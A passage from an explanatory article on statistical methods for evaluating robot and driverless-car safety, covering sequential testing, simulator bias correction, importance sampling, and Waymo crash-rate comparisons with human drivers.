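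They also give a bound for continuous scores that covers every threshold at once. An evaluator could apply it to peak force, but it is looser than the simple bound. If the force stayed below 100 N in all 50 rollouts, it would show only that at most about 17% of rollouts exceed 100 N. An evaluator who had fixed the limit at 100 N before the test could use the simple bound and claim at most 5.8%. This is a good reason to set safety limits in advance.

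Evaluators often want to stop early when one policy is clearly better, or to add trials when the result is unclear. With an ordinary test, each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test, STEP, that avoids this problem. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an overall false-positive rate, such as 5%. STEP divides that rate equally among the possible stopping points, then calculates how large a difference justifies stopping at each one.

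The table shows how many trials per policy STEP needed. The physical comparisons used a 5% false-positive rate and the simulated ones used 1%.

| Task | Success rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean up a spill (physical) | 28% and 80% | 8–13 |
| Fold a towel (physical) | 56% and 92% | 19–23 |
| Put a carrot on a plate (physical) | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulated) | 8% and 39% | 36 |
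| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulated) | 40% and 56% | 131 |
| Stack a cube (simulated) | 0% and 3% | 225 |

The results are ranges because the researchers tried different maximum numbers of trials. The spill test measured generalisation by comparing one policy's results with familiar and unfamiliar objects. For the carrot task, Snyder and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would require up to 500 trials per policy, about ten times the usual number.

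The cube result is the most relevant to safety. STEP works for any yes-or-no outcome, so an evaluator could use it to compare violations instead of successes. Distinguishing a policy that never violates a constraint from one that does so in 3% of trials might take a few hundred trials, which is feasible in a simulator but tedious on hardware. STEP also doesn't account for how severe a violation is.

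### Adding simulated trials to physical ones

Simulated trials are cheap but may be biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct the bias with a small number of paired trials, in which the robot attempts the same task with the same object in reality and in simulation. The two-stage version of their estimate is simple:

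estimated performance = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

If the simulator's results are ten percentage points too high on average, the second term lowers the estimate by about ten points. The method, SureSim, also gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in this correction.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For a policy that puts objects on a plate, the correlation between paired real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 further simulations, the average width of the confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimate that the simulations saved over 25% of the physical trials otherwise needed for similar precision. For the VLA π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. When they left out the hardest starting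 position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations no longer helped.

*Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for precise manipulation, uses the same kind of correction. It builds its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from images.

SureSim's experiments measured progress on the task, and the method would probably help much less with rare violations. If 60 paired trials and 50,000 further simulations all ran without a violation, the simulations would show that violations are very rare in the simulator. But only the pairs would provide evidence about violations that happen in reality and not in simulation, and with 60 clean pairs the rate of these could still be as high as 4.9%. More simulations can't lower that figure. Without further assumptions about the simulator, the rule of three still applies to the physical trials.

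### Making rare failures common

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), the Go2, a four-legged robot, failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 rollouts. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 2,800 rollouts to expect one failure and 280,000 to expect 100. Even with 100 failures, the evaluator would know the failure rate only to within about 20%.

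Importance sampling reduces this number by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in use, then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in actual use and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure receives the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimated failure rate over N trials is

(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) × 1[trial i fails]

For example, suppose a person steps into a delivery robot's path on one trip in 1,000. The robot hits one in five of these people and never hits anyone otherwise, so its true collision rate is one in 5,000 trips, or 0.02%. An evaluator simulates 1,000 trips and has a person step out in half of them. This produces about 100 collisions, a raw rate of 10%, which is 500 times too high. Weighting each collision by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 corrects the estimate to 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.02%. With ordinary sampling, it would take about 500,000 trips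 to see 100 collisions.

The estimate depends heavily on p(x). If people step out on one trip in 100, the collision rate is ten times higher, even though the robot behaves the same in the test. The test must also include every condition in which the robot can fail, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) notes. If the delivery robot also drives into glass doors and the test has none, the estimate will miss those failures without any warning. The Go2 evaluation guards against this by mixing some ordinary sampling into the test, so every scenario remains possible.

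Long rollouts are a further problem when the evaluator changes the probabilities at every step, because the weights multiply. A weight of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a total weight of almost 14,000, while 0.9 at each step gives about 0.00003, so a few rollouts can dominate the estimate.

Failures can also come from randomness in the policy's own choices. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights so that a rare event becomes more common, then correct for the change. They tested the method on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their experiments didn't involve robots, but many robot policies also choose actions partly at random, so the method might work for them too.

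Failure search, or falsification, uses an optimisation or reinforcement learning algorithm to look for conditions that make the policy fail, such as an unusual combination of lighting and object positions. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), these methods usually cover only a limited part of the conditions that lead to failure.

A failure found this way proves that a hazard exists, at least in the simulator, and developers can try to fix it. But it doesn't show how often the policy fails. If a search finds 40 failures in 1,000 attempts, the 4% mostly reflects how good the search is. A better search might find 400 failures in the same policy. If a search finds none, the policy may still fail in conditions the search didn't cover.

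To turn these results into a rate, the evaluator has to know how likely the search was to try each condition and how common that condition is in use. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* attempts something similar with 118 selected driving scenarios, weighting each one and combining the passes and failures into an accident rate. The scenarios last 15 seconds each, about half an hour in total, so the accuracy of that rate depends almost entirely on the weights.

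### How far driverless cars have to drive

Once robots are in use, their records can contain far more experience than any trial. Driverless cars have the longest such records among the systems considered here, and their exposure is easy to measure in miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the zero-failure calculation gives about 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. The other rows of the table allow for failures, and the last row uses a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

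| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if similar to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance for deaths and about 500 years to cover the last. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before release by test driving. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

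EVwire reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by March 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week. At that pace, it would pass 275 million miles in about 14 weeks, but reaching 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

Even 220 million miles are too few for a firm conclusion about deaths. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would average about 2.4 deaths over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have no deaths about 9% of the time, so a record of no deaths would not establish with 95% confidence that the fleet was safer.

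### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparisons of injuries are more informative. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human behind the wheel. It divides crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's rates with human rates calculated from state mileage data and police-reported crashes. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

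The figure for serious injuries is probably based on very few crashes. Waymo's website later gave a human rate of 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, which would mean about 12 such crashes over 56.7 million miles. An 85% reduction would leave about two. With so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction would run from roughly 40% to 98%, even if we knew the human rate exactly.

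The March 2026 figures that EVwire reports give each reduction as both a percentage and a number of crashes, so we can estimate how many crashes each percentage is based on.

| Severity | Reduction | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | about 48 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | about 370 | about 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | about 860 | about 155 |

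If we treat the human rates as exact, the 95% interval is about 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 82% to 99% for serious ones. Waymo's cars may be especially good at avoiding severe crashes, but three crashes are too few to establish this. The figures are also the company's own and aren't peer-reviewed.

Matching matters because human crash rates vary a lot between places. Waymo puts the human rate of serious crashes at 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. If an evaluator used the combined rate of 0.21 as the benchmark, a fleet that drove only in Phoenix and had the same rate as human drivers there would look about twice as safe as human drivers. Waymo therefore reports cities separately as well as together, and it left Atlanta out of one update because it had driven too few miles there.

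Matching human and automated driving by city can still leave differences in roads, weather and time of day. The human average can also include people who are tired, drunk or driving old cars, so beating it doesn't show that a system is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

The records are another source of uncertainty. Waymo supplies its own mileage and reports its crashes to the US road safety regulator, while the human rates rely on police reports that miss many crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported. If Waymo reports minor crashes more completely than people do, an unadjusted comparison makes its cars look worse than they are, while too large an adjustment would make them look better than they are. Human driving also changes over time, with deaths per 100 million miles falling from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

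Many versions of the software drove the 220 million miles. The total is good evidence of the service's past safety, but a new version could be safer or less safe. To find out, an evaluator would need crash rates by version, and each version has driven far fewer miles.

None of these problems is a strong reason to dismiss an 82% reduction in injury crashes. For the cars to be no safer than human drivers, the estimated human crash rate would have to be more than five times too high. Errors in matching and reporting could much more easily produce a smaller difference, such as 20%.

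### Records for other robots

The studies of robot arms and mobile robots described above report test results, not injuries per hour of use, so they can't support a comparison like Waymo's. Such a comparison would need a count of incidents by severity, a measure of exposure, and a comparable incident rate for people or conventional machines doing the same work.

Exposure is harder to define for these robots than for cars. To show at 95% confidence that a robot injures somebody less than once in 100,000 hours, its operators would need about 300,000 hours without an injury. A hundred robots working 2,000 hours a year each would accumulate those hours in 18 months. But if the claim covers only hours when people are within reach, and those make up a tenth of the total, it would take 15 years. A record that counts every hour could make a robot look safe just because it usually works alone.
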